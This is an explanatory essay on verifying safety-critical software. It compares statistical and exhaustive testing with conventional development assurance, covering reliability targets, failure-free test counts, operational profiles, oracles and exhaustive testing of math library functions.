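# Exhaustive and Statistical Testing Compared with Standard Engineering Practice for Safety-Critical Software

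## The methods and the reliability targets

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the software that moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors or works the brakes in cars. The engineers who build it must make failures very rare and convince somebody, usually a regulator, that they have done so before the software goes into service. Over several decades they have settled on a standard practice for both: write down exactly what the software must do, have people and tools check the code, test it in stages, and bring in outsiders to check the whole. A rival approach is to run the software on every input it could ever receive or, where that is infeasible, on a very large random sample of the inputs it will meet in use, since machine time costs little compared with engineers' time. Comparing the two approaches requires some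 terms from reliability engineering, and one small example can illustrate most of them.

### A reactor trip

A computer that protects a nuclear reactor might read four pressure sensors many times a second. If the pressure climbs too high, it must trip the plant, that is, stop the chain reaction. The rule might be, for example, to trip when at least two of the four sensors read above 160 bar. This rule is the *specification*, a statement of what the software must do. A *formal* specification puts the rule in a mathematical language, which removes any doubt about, say, whether a reading of exactly 160 counts.

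Suppose the programmer took a shortcut and wrote "trip when the average of the four readings is above 160". That is a *fault*, a mistake in the requirements, design or code that can make the software behave wrongly. It can go unnoticed for years, because in an ordinary pressure surge all four readings climb together and the average passes 160 at about the same moment as the second sensor. But if two sensors have stuck at 150 while the other two climb to 165, the average is 157.5 and the reactor keeps running. That occasion is a *failure*. One fault may cause many failures or none, depending on what happens at the plant.

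Testing requires an *oracle*, a means of deciding whether an output is correct. It can be an engineer with a calculator, an older system, or a second program that another team wrote from the same specification. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) warn in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for the European Space Agency, that real oracles can pass wrong outputs and flag right ones. For example, if the second team also averaged the sensor readings, its program would pass the first program's wrong outputs every time.

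How much the fault matters depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs the software will receive in use. If two sensors stick in one emergency out of 5,000, the averaging fault adds 1/5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, to the *probability of failure on demand*. This is the chance that software that acts only occasionally, such as a reactor trip, fails when it is needed. Littlewood and Strigini call the fault's contribution its "size". The same code would have a larger fault in a plant with less reliable sensors.

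Flight control software runs continuously rather than in response to separate demands, so engineers specify its reliability as a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour. This difference also affects what counts as one input. Reactor emergencies are far apart, so testers can reasonably treat each as an independent draw from the profile. A flight control computer receives a stream of readings, each similar to the last, so a whole stretch of flight may have to count as a single input. If the software reads two variables per cycle for 100 cycles, that input is a point in a 200-dimensional space.

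Code does not wear out, and the averaging program will do the same thing every time it gets the same readings with the same contents of memory. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore classes every software failure as "systematic", as opposed to the random failures of hardware. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, in the draft chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, argues that statistics can still apply to software, although some people conclude from this label that it cannot. He agrees that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but the process that delivers the inputs may be random, and then the failures are random too. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, separates the fault mechanism, which is deterministic, from the failure process, which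 is not. The failure process is uncertain because nobody knows when two sensors will next stick during a surge, or which inputs will trigger the remaining faults.

### What a project normally does

British nuclear inspectors work from *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and the sequence in it fairly represents strict practice.

Work starts with the specification, which has to cover timing, data volumes and accuracy as well as functions. For the most important class of systems, ONR wants engineers to "animate" the specification where they reasonably can, running it as a simulation so that everyone involved can see what they are asking for. This is worthwhile because most later checks compare the software with the specification, so errors in the specification carry through them. In another chapter, *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, Ladkin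 describes two ways a specification can go wrong. The team may overlook a circumstance, or specialists in different parts of the system may write contradictory requirements that no program could satisfy together. If the reactor's own designers had written "average", code that met the specification exactly would still fail to trip the reactor. A project with a formal specification can also attempt a *formal proof*, a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by machine, that the code or design meets the specification.

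Programmers then write the code under restrictions. ONR's list discourages recursion (routines that call themselves) and allocating memory while the program runs, partly because the tools that later check the code cannot handle either. In *code review*, people or programs read the code to find faults without running it. An *inspection* is a formal code review, and engineers call review by a program *static analysis*. At Sizewell B, an English power station whose main protection software has about 100,000 lines, analysts checked the code with a tool called MALPAS. According to Littlewood, this was the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, and the analysis still failed on some of the more complex parts of the code.

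Engineers test single units first, then units joined together, then the whole system. They choose most test cases by hand, based on the requirements and on boundary values (159, 160 and 161 bar). *Coverage* is the share of some set of program elements that the tests have exercised. ONR expects the tests to run every line at least once, to cover branches (the alternative outcomes of each decision) for the two higher classes, and also to cover whole paths through the code for the top class. Experiments are needed to measure how much these targets help in finding faults. A single test with all four sensors high runs the line containing the averaging fault and still trips the reactor, so line coverage can be complete while the fault goes undetected. After installation, the full system runs on site for an extended period before active commissioning, for example 12 months for a top-class reactor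 system.

The last step is independent assessment, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods and tools. If the team finds many faults, ONR requires the plant's operator to review the production process, not just correct the faults, because whatever let those faults through may have let through others.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses the term "development assurance" for the planned activities that give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. For software, it refers to DO-178, an industry document on developing and checking airborne code.

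### Statistical and exhaustive testing

In *statistical testing* the engineers do not pick the cases. They build a generator that draws inputs at random from the operational profile, run a great many of them, let an automatic oracle judge each one, and count the failures. For the reactor function the generator would be a plant simulator, producing surges and stuck sensors in the proportions that the real plant will see. The result is an estimate of the probability of failure on demand, or an upper bound on it, which hand-picked cases cannot supply because nobody knows how their mixture relates to real use. The method also meets each fault with a probability that matches the fault's size, so the averaging fault would turn up about once in 5,000 tests. The number of runs grows as the target tightens, and the answer is only as good as the profile. If the engineers believed that sensors never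 stick, the generator would never produce the case, and a million clean runs would be no evidence about it. ONR highly recommends statistical testing but observes that manufacturers generally do not do it. (*Random testing* is a looser term. It covers randomly generated inputs from any distribution, and its usual purpose is to find faults.)

*Exhaustive testing* means running every possible input, or every case within a stated bound. It uses no sample, so it needs no operational profile or confidence level, and if the oracle is right, a clean run shows that the software is correct for those inputs. It is the one exception to the computing pioneer Edsger Dijkstra's maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Whether it is feasible depends on the number of cases. If each of the four pressure sensors delivers only "high" or "normal", the voting rule has 16 cases.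 If each delivers a 12-bit number, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion, which would take nearly nine years to run at a million tests a second, even without accounting for earlier readings. The FAA therefore allows for exhaustive tests on simple systems with few functions. For complex or integrated systems, it accepts that such tests may be impossible, or impractical because of their number, and offers development assurance instead.

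### The targets

The best-known reliability target in the field comes from civil aviation. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity, and a catastrophic one, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the 10⁻⁹ figure starts from a target of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. The calculation simply assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them allows each less than one accident in a billion hours.

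A target of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, is easier to justify for a fleet than for a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. They do not find the requirement unreasonable. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a target of 10⁻¹² failures per hour.

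The aviation figure, however, excludes software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini. RTCA, the industry body behind DO-178, wrote in the 1992 edition that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not give results that could be trusted to the level required, so it set no numerical requirement for software. Littlewood writes that a reader can only assume the recommended practices are somehow sufficient for 10⁻⁹, and that he knows of no evidence that they are. He seems right that this is a gap. If a flight control system has to reach 10⁻⁹ and cannot work without its software, the software has to be about that reliable even without a numerical requirement.

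IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for both software and hardware through four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The bands below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) and Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Concepts and Requirements*. They cover only dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per hour, continuous operation |
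|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen and Rausand describe SIL 2 as less than one failure in 100 demands or, for continuous operation, less than one in 100 years. If the averaging fault were its only fault, the reactor function would fall in the SIL 3 band. Ladkin explains that the lower limits of the bands mark the strongest claim the standard permits, although read literally they would require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands.

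He has a more serious complaint about the middle column. The standard's measure there is roughly the fraction of time during which equipment cannot respond, for instance because a relay failed undetected after its last check. Faulty software is always ready to respond but occasionally gives the wrong answer. Under his assumptions, it scores zero on this measure however often it is wrong. People, including ONR, use the bands for software anyway. The right-hand column doesn't have this problem, because the standard's measure there is the failure rate itself.

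Reliability targets for reactor protection are less demanding. The original requirement for the computer-based primary system at Sizewell B was 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Littlewood reports that experts agreed the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴, which proved sufficient after the plant's wider safety case was re-examined. ONR now treats 10⁻⁴ as the best claim that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system, normally at 95 to 99% confidence. Without a robust justification, it limits the claim to about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands.

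Nuclear plants can accept such failure probabilities because emergencies are rare and other systems back up the computer. With one demand a year, 10⁻⁴ means one missed trip in 10,000 years on average. At Sizewell B, the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system.

### What it means for one method to beat another

Suppose two teams each spend a month on the reactor software. Team A tests extreme values by hand and removes twenty faults, each of which would have caused a failure in one demand out of a million. Team B runs statistical tests and removes only the averaging fault. Team A finds twenty times as many faults per hour of work, but Team B prevents more failures in the delivered software. It cuts the probability of failure on demand by 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as Team A's 2 × 10⁻⁵.

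The numbers are invented, but real faults vary this much. Littlewood reproduces a 1984 analysis by Edward Adams of problem reports from nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults were so small that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. The largest kind appeared about every 19 months and made up no more than about 1% of the faults in any product. Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guidelines describe another problem with counting faults: a tester who needs five repairs to fix one weakness has "found" more faults than a colleague who fixes it at the first attempt. Still, statistical testing is not the better way to improve software in general. Once the large faults are gone, B's random draws may run for months without finding anything, while A's directed tests keep finding small ones.

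A method can also be preferable because it supports a better justified claim about future failures, even if it removes no faults. If team B runs tens of thousands more demands without a failure, the software's reliability does not change, but the regulator now has evidence for a specific reliability figure. Team A may have produced excellent software but have no way to show how good it is. Littlewood sees the same limitation in evidence that a supplier followed good practice, which at best indicates what such practice achieves on average, not how reliable this particular program is. Formal proof supports a different type of claim, that the program has no faults of a certain kind. Littlewood points out that if the proof turns out to contain an error, nobody knows anything about the failure rate.

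Finding and repairing faults can make reliability harder to measure. A repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so according to Littlewood the conservative approach is to treat the software as a new program after each repair and count only the failure-free running time since then.

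## What failure-free testing can prove

If a reactor's trip software fails in one emergency in 1,000, a test drawn at random from the operational profile passes with probability 0.999. The probability that n independent tests all pass is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 tests and about 1% for 4,600. Software that fails more often is even less likely to pass them all. So if engineers run 4,600 tests and see no failure, statisticians say they have 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³.

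To turn this into a formula, let p be the bound the engineers want to claim and a the risk they accept that a clean run was luck (1% in the example). A run of n tests without failure supports the claim when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the condition simplifies to

n ≥ ln(1/a) / p.

At 99% confidence, ln(1/a) is 4.6, so the engineers need 4.6/p failure-free tests. The last column below assumes a minute per test, which is realistic. Kuball (2024) reports in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* that EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, put a strain detector through more than 3,000 random tests of about 60 seconds each.

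| Bound on the probability of failure on demand | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Running time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 460 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 10½ months |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% increases the number of failure-free tests required from 3.0/p to 9.2/p, while making the bound p ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The number does not depend on program size, so a program of a hundred lines and one of a million need the same number of failure-free tests for the same claim. The work of reviewing or proving code, by contrast, grows with the amount of code.

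An annex to IEC 61508 gives numbers of this kind. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces them while criticising the whole approach. The annex uses the strict end of each band. For SIL 3, which covers probabilities of failure on demand from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, it lists 46,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence, although 4,600 would be enough to put the software just inside the band.

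Nuclear projects have run tests on this scale. Sizewell B's primary protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support its 10⁻³ claim, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) ran 10,000 simulated accidents on the system that protects an experimental loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, as they describe in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*. No test triggered a software fault, so by the formula the probability of failure on demand is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

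At these levels machine time is a small part of the cost. EDF spent £50,000 to £70,000 on showing that a set of motor protection relays would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. The formula asks for 460 clean tests, a working day at a minute each. But Kuball gives three to six months for specifying the tests and about six more for running and analysing them. (The price also covered some tests that targeted particular concerns and did not sample the profile.)

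### A billion hours

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of number of tests. Software with failure rate λ runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt), so showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ takes 4.6/λ failure-free hours. For the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

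In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli modeled the testing of a control program that runs the same code on a fresh input 10 to 100 times a second. They assumed that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. With K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is practically equal to 1 − e^(−Kpt). Failures then arrive at random at a constant rate, much as hardware failures do. Butler and Finelli point out that testing is harder if p changes during a flight, because engineers must estimate it separately for each phase.

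Butler and Finelli consider the classic life test, which runs several copies at once, replaces any that fail, and stops after a set number of failures. Its expected duration is the mean time to failure multiplied by the number of failures and divided by the number of copies. They require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure then takes about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They add that budgets seldom allow more than ten copies.

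Even the 114 years is optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure would accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. To cut that risk to about 1%, while rejecting a good system no more than 5% of the time, the engineers must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Showing that a system meets the looser FAA figure with 99% confidence would still take 52 years of failure-free testing with 10,000 copies.

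Computers have become much faster since then. If an emulator ran flight software at 100 times real time, 10,000 of them would get through 4.6 billion hours in about six months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but add that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle (discussed below) then become the limit. They also deny having set a numerical ceiling on what testing can show, although later writers often attribute a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to them. The claims engineers can make depend on the system and on how much testing they can pay for.

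### How often the function runs

The most useful result in Butler and Finelli's paper may be one they set aside. They keep the target at 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, assume a test takes 0.1 seconds, and vary how often the software receives an input in operation. The times are the expected wait for one failure of software that just meets the target.

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
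| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A function that runs once a day can meet the hourly target with a failure probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per input, while the program that handles ten inputs a second needs 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. When testing the once-a-day function, testers also skip the idle time between inputs, which is nearly all of the day.

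Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much in practice. Engineers can't slow a flight control system down to make it testable. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so 0.1 seconds per input is optimistic, even before counting the time the oracle needs. A failure-free run that gives 99% confidence also takes 4.6 times as long as the expected wait for one failure, or about six years for the once-a-day function.

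Their objections are much weaker for protection systems, which their paper does not cover. If a reactor trip function receives one demand a year, running 46,000 one-minute tests without failure takes 32 days and supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each test covers a year's demand, whereas software that runs continuously would need 46,000 years of failure-free running to support the same hourly rate. Whether testing can justify a strict hourly target therefore depends largely on how often the function has to act. This gives designers a reason to put the critical job into a separate, simple subsystem that seldom acts. Littlewood and Strigini recommended such separation in 1993 because it makes a system easier to evaluate.

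### The odds of another clean run

A 99% confidence statement means that software falling short of the claim would pass the test at most one time in a hundred. It does not give the probability that the tested program will run for its next 1,000 hours without failing. To calculate that probability, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate λ and revises them as evidence comes in.

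Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the rate, and represents this by giving every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible, since a program with rate λ would have survived that long only with probability e^(−λt₀). The observer's revised belief about λ follows the curve t₀e^(−λt₀). To get the chance of surviving a further t hours, average e^(−λt) over that curve. The result is

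t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after any failure-free period a program has an even chance of another of the same length. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion without failure.

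Littlewood and Strigini admit that their uninformed observer is unrealistic, since engineers normally know something about how a program was developed. They therefore also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their solutions, the observer already puts that chance at 45.8% before the test, and in another at 49.9%. The test adds almost nothing, so the belief must come from elsewhere, such as good engineering. The choice between Bayesian and classical methods also matters little here, because the two generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

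Assessors can seldom defend one exact set of starting beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a collection of such sets and derive the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them gives. An assessor can then quote a figure that does not depend on choosing a favorable set.

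### Testing and fixing

In ordinary projects, testers find failures and programmers repair the faults behind them. Software improves this way, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the running time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054.

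Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so as they are repaired, the remaining faults are rarer and harder to find. Edward Adams's data on nine IBM products include many faults that would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sort his data into eight classes by frequency. The two rarest classes, whose faults each appear once in about 1,580 years or less often, account for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two most frequent classes account for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly varies between products.

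Commercial users can ignore a fault that appears once in 5,000 years, but aircraft makers cannot if the failure it causes is catastrophic. Five thousand years is about 44 million hours, so one such fault has a failure rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 23 times the aviation limit. *Looking for needles in haystacks* (2026), a talk by the British safety consultancy Adelard, notes that testing is unlikely to find even bugs that appear once in 100 years, the SIL 2 limit for continuous operation.

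*Reliability growth models* fit a curve to the times between successive failures as a program is tested and repaired, then extend it to predict how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini consider these predictions accurate in many cases for modest reliability targets, provided that the tests represent real use and that engineers check each model's past predictions against what happened next.

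Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier NASA experiment on six programs to test whether such a model could reach much stricter targets. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. A straight line fits the logarithms of these probabilities reasonably well and implies that each further repair divides the failure probability by about four. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at 0.1 seconds per input. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last necessary bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

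Without the model, the expected wait for one failure was 1.14 million years, so extrapolation shortens the wait by a factor of about three. It cannot shorten it much more, because the last bug that testers need to find causes failures only a few times more often than the target allows. Even this gain depends on the trend holding for eleven powers of ten beyond the data. Butler and Finelli also tried an easier case, with one input a minute, tests that run 1,000 times faster than real time, and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Finding the last bug then takes between 19 and 66 years.

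Repairs are also less reliable than most growth models assume. Littlewood and Strigini write that the models generally treat each fix as perfect or smooth out the occasional setback, but the damage from one bad fix has no upper limit. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced came from earlier attempts to fix something else. In some large systems, reliability levels off after a long history of fixes because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

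### The right inputs

Every figure so far assumes that the tests follow the real operational profile. Suppose the generator in the reactor example omits stuck sensors, which accompany one emergency in 5,000, and the software fails whenever they occur. After 46,000 tests without a failure, engineers can claim that the software fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the emergencies the generator produces. The omitted emergencies add 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the true failure probability can be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴. Running 100 times as many tests lowers the claim to 10⁻⁶, but the true probability is still at least 2 × 10⁻⁴. To justify a claim of 10⁻⁴, engineers therefore need grounds for believing that the situations they left out make up, in total, much less than one demand in 10,000.

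Bishop and Povyakalo analyse the milder case in which the tests include every kind of demand but in the wrong proportions. In their example, 3,000 clean tests over five kinds of demand support a bound of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. One kind received only six tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it makes up 10.2% instead, the bound rises fortyfold to 4 × 10⁻², because six clean tests are compatible with software that fails on 39% of such demands, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

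The remedy takes relatively few extra tests if engineers know which kinds of demand they are unsure about. Running 300 extra tests on the doubtful kind lowers the worst case to about 2.2 × 10⁻³. Running 300 extra on each of the five kinds preserves the original bound under a shift of that size in any of them. For very rare kinds of demand, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of five tests each, so fifty such kinds would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a 10⁻³ claim. These extra tests do not protect against conditions that nobody has thought of.

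The profiles that engineers use in practice vary in quality. Chu and colleagues started from the reactor's existing risk assessment, which lists the combinations of component failures that can lead to an accident, with their probabilities. They sampled from that list, simulated the physics of each accident, and sent the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows to the real protection system as electrical signals. The profile is as good as the risk assessment, which engineers had compiled for other purposes and could check separately. EDF's relay tests weighted four protective functions equally, which looks more like a convention than a measurement. If nearly all demands in service fell on one function, Bishop and Povyakalo's method would raise the bound by up to four times, for example from 10⁻² to 4 × 10⁻².

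### The right verdicts

An oracle that misses failures weakens a claim in a similar way. If it misses half of all failures at random, a clean run shows only that the failures it can detect are rarer than p, so the bound on all failures is 2p. If it misses nine in ten, the bound is 10p, and 4,600 clean tests support 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³. Engineers can compensate for random misses with more tests. But if the oracle averages the four sensor readings as the program does, no amount of testing will reveal the averaging fault, which contributes its full 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability.

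Judging outputs can be difficult even when the question seems simple. Chu and colleagues only needed to know whether the system tripped in time. They first calculated when each trip should come by assuming that the system read its inputs every 0.3 seconds, and found many early and late trips that they could not explain. The interval actually varied between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. They reran all 10,000 cases with an added timing signal and without artificial noise on the inputs, and counted a trip as successful if it came within half a second. They attributed the few remaining oddities to inaccuracy in the hardware that converts the signals.

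In the first round, one test had appeared to end with no trip. The engineers could not reproduce it and blamed the test equipment. They may well have been right, but the claim depends on that judgement. If the software was at fault, one failure in 10,000 tests raises the 99% confidence bound on the failure probability from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the system contains a fault nobody has located.

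Such doubts matter more as the target gets stricter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test equipment would report a pass whatever the software did. Bad software then has at least a 5% chance of passing any number of tests, so no amount of testing can raise the confidence above 95%. A six-month run on 10,000 emulators would be worth little unless engineers had better grounds for trusting the emulators and the oracle than for trusting the flight software.

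### Independent tests

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate tests, which is correct only if the tests are independent. This assumption is reasonable for reactor protection. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that operators normally reset the system after a trip, so the software starts each demand in the same state.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor is not quite sure that the tests are statistically independent. Their model has two parameters, the probability of failure on demand and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second equals 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so software that fails on slightly more than one demand in 10,000 has a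 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. Salako and Zhao mention that successes might cluster like this because the tests are all easier than real demands or because the oracle is wrong.

They then suppose that the assessor is only a little sceptical, with 5% belief in positive correlation between tests and 5% in negative. As clean tests accumulate, the confidence such an assessor can defend in a bound of 10⁻⁴ first rises, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look more like evidence of tests that cannot fail than of good software. This is a worst-case result, which places all of the doubt where it lowers confidence most. The assessor in this model also never considers that the software might contain no faults. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor does consider this.

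Daniels and Tudor are more critical. They think the assumption that every run has the same chance of success is unwarranted in most cases, because programs keep state. In one example, a program fails when its 16-bit counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

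Both examples show that failure-free testing does not prove a program correct, but neither violates the bound on the failure rate. After 35,040 clean hours, the formula supports a failure rate below 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the leap-day program's one failure in four years is a rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The bound can be wrong, however, when engineers add up hours from several machines. A thousand copies of the leap-day program run over the same period give 35 million clean hours and an apparent bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each copy still fails at 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than 200 times the bound, and they all fail on the same day. Running 10,000 copies in parallel, as in Butler and Finelli's table, shortens a test only if the copies run under independent conditions for long enough to reach whatever state causes the failure. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies that run for an hour each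 give no confidence that the software will run for two.

### Unchanged software

Daniels and Tudor agree with Littlewood that the count of failure-free hours restarts after a repair. They compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failure with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had the fault behind each failure repaired. Neither program has any known faults at the end, but engineers should expect new failures if they run the second for another 10,000 hours. Daniels and Tudor would keep data from before a change only if the engineers can justify it, and they restrict any claim based on the test to the hardware used in it.

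EDF's strain detector had to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units within seven seconds, but in random tests it stayed silent on some changes just beyond that limit. An undocumented feature had rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration, ran a fresh set of tests and saw no failures. Random tests of a new valve controller also exposed a configuration error, which arose because EDF lacked information about the device's control method. In both cases, once the engineers had dealt with the problem, further tests supplied the evidence for a claim.

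Rerunning 3,000 one-minute tests takes about two days. Each repair requires another 32 days of testing for a 10⁻⁴ claim and more than ten months for a 10⁻⁵ claim, so a project with a strict target needs software that is already nearly free of large faults when statistical testing begins. Repeated reruns also lower the confidence level. If the repairs do not work, each attempt gives bad software another 1% chance of passing by luck, and after ten attempts the chance that it has passed at least once is nearly 10%.

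## When every case can be tested

With a reliable oracle, exhaustive testing avoids the problems with operational profiles, independence and confidence levels that limit statistical testing. Engineers still have to rerun every case after a repair, but the reruns don't give faulty software extra chances to pass by luck. Exhaustive testing is practical only when the number of cases is small enough to run them all.

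### Counting the cases

A function of one 32-bit number has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. A computer running a billion tests a second would finish in about four seconds. Real tests take longer, partly because an oracle has to check each answer. According to a comment in the code of Oil Shell, a command-line program, a single-threaded test of every 32-bit floating-point number (the usual computer format for fractions) takes 12 minutes. The developers of the programming language Rust say their own test of all these numbers takes about an hour.

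A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years, or about three weeks if 10,000 machines shared the work. If the program's output also depends on earlier readings, each test is a sequence of readings, and the number of possible tests multiplies with every step.

| Input | Number of cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
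| Four high/normal signals | 16 | negligible |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| Four 12-bit readings | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 days |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Four high/normal signals over 20 cycles | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| Four 12-bit readings over two cycles | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |

Only very small functions run fast enough for a billion tests a second. EDF's strain detector needed a minute per test, and at that rate testing every value of even one 32-bit number would take about 8,200 years.

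### Mathematical functions

Mathematical routines such as sine and logarithm are the best candidates for exhaustive testing, because many take a single number, store nothing between calls and have an exact right answer. Programmers do not always test them this way. Dawson (2014), in *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, describes a blog post that advertised fast new rounding functions, but the one for rounding up gave wrong answers for many numbers, including 1.

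Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, tested the 32-bit, one-argument functions of 13 widely used libraries on every input. They checked the results against MPFR, a library that calculates to as many digits as the user asks for. They measured errors in units of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so a perfectly rounded answer is never off by more than half a unit. Square root was perfectly rounded in every library that has it. Many other functions were off by one to three units at worst. In five of the libraries, the lgamma function was off by as much as 7.5 million units on some input, which leaves almost no correct digits.

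These are true maximums because every input was tested. For functions of two arguments, such as x to the power y, Gladman and colleagues faced about 2⁶¹ usable pairs, too many to test, so they searched for large errors instead. They split the range of inputs into parts, tested at least a million random points in each, and kept subdividing the parts with the largest errors. The largest error they found is only a lower limit on the true maximum.

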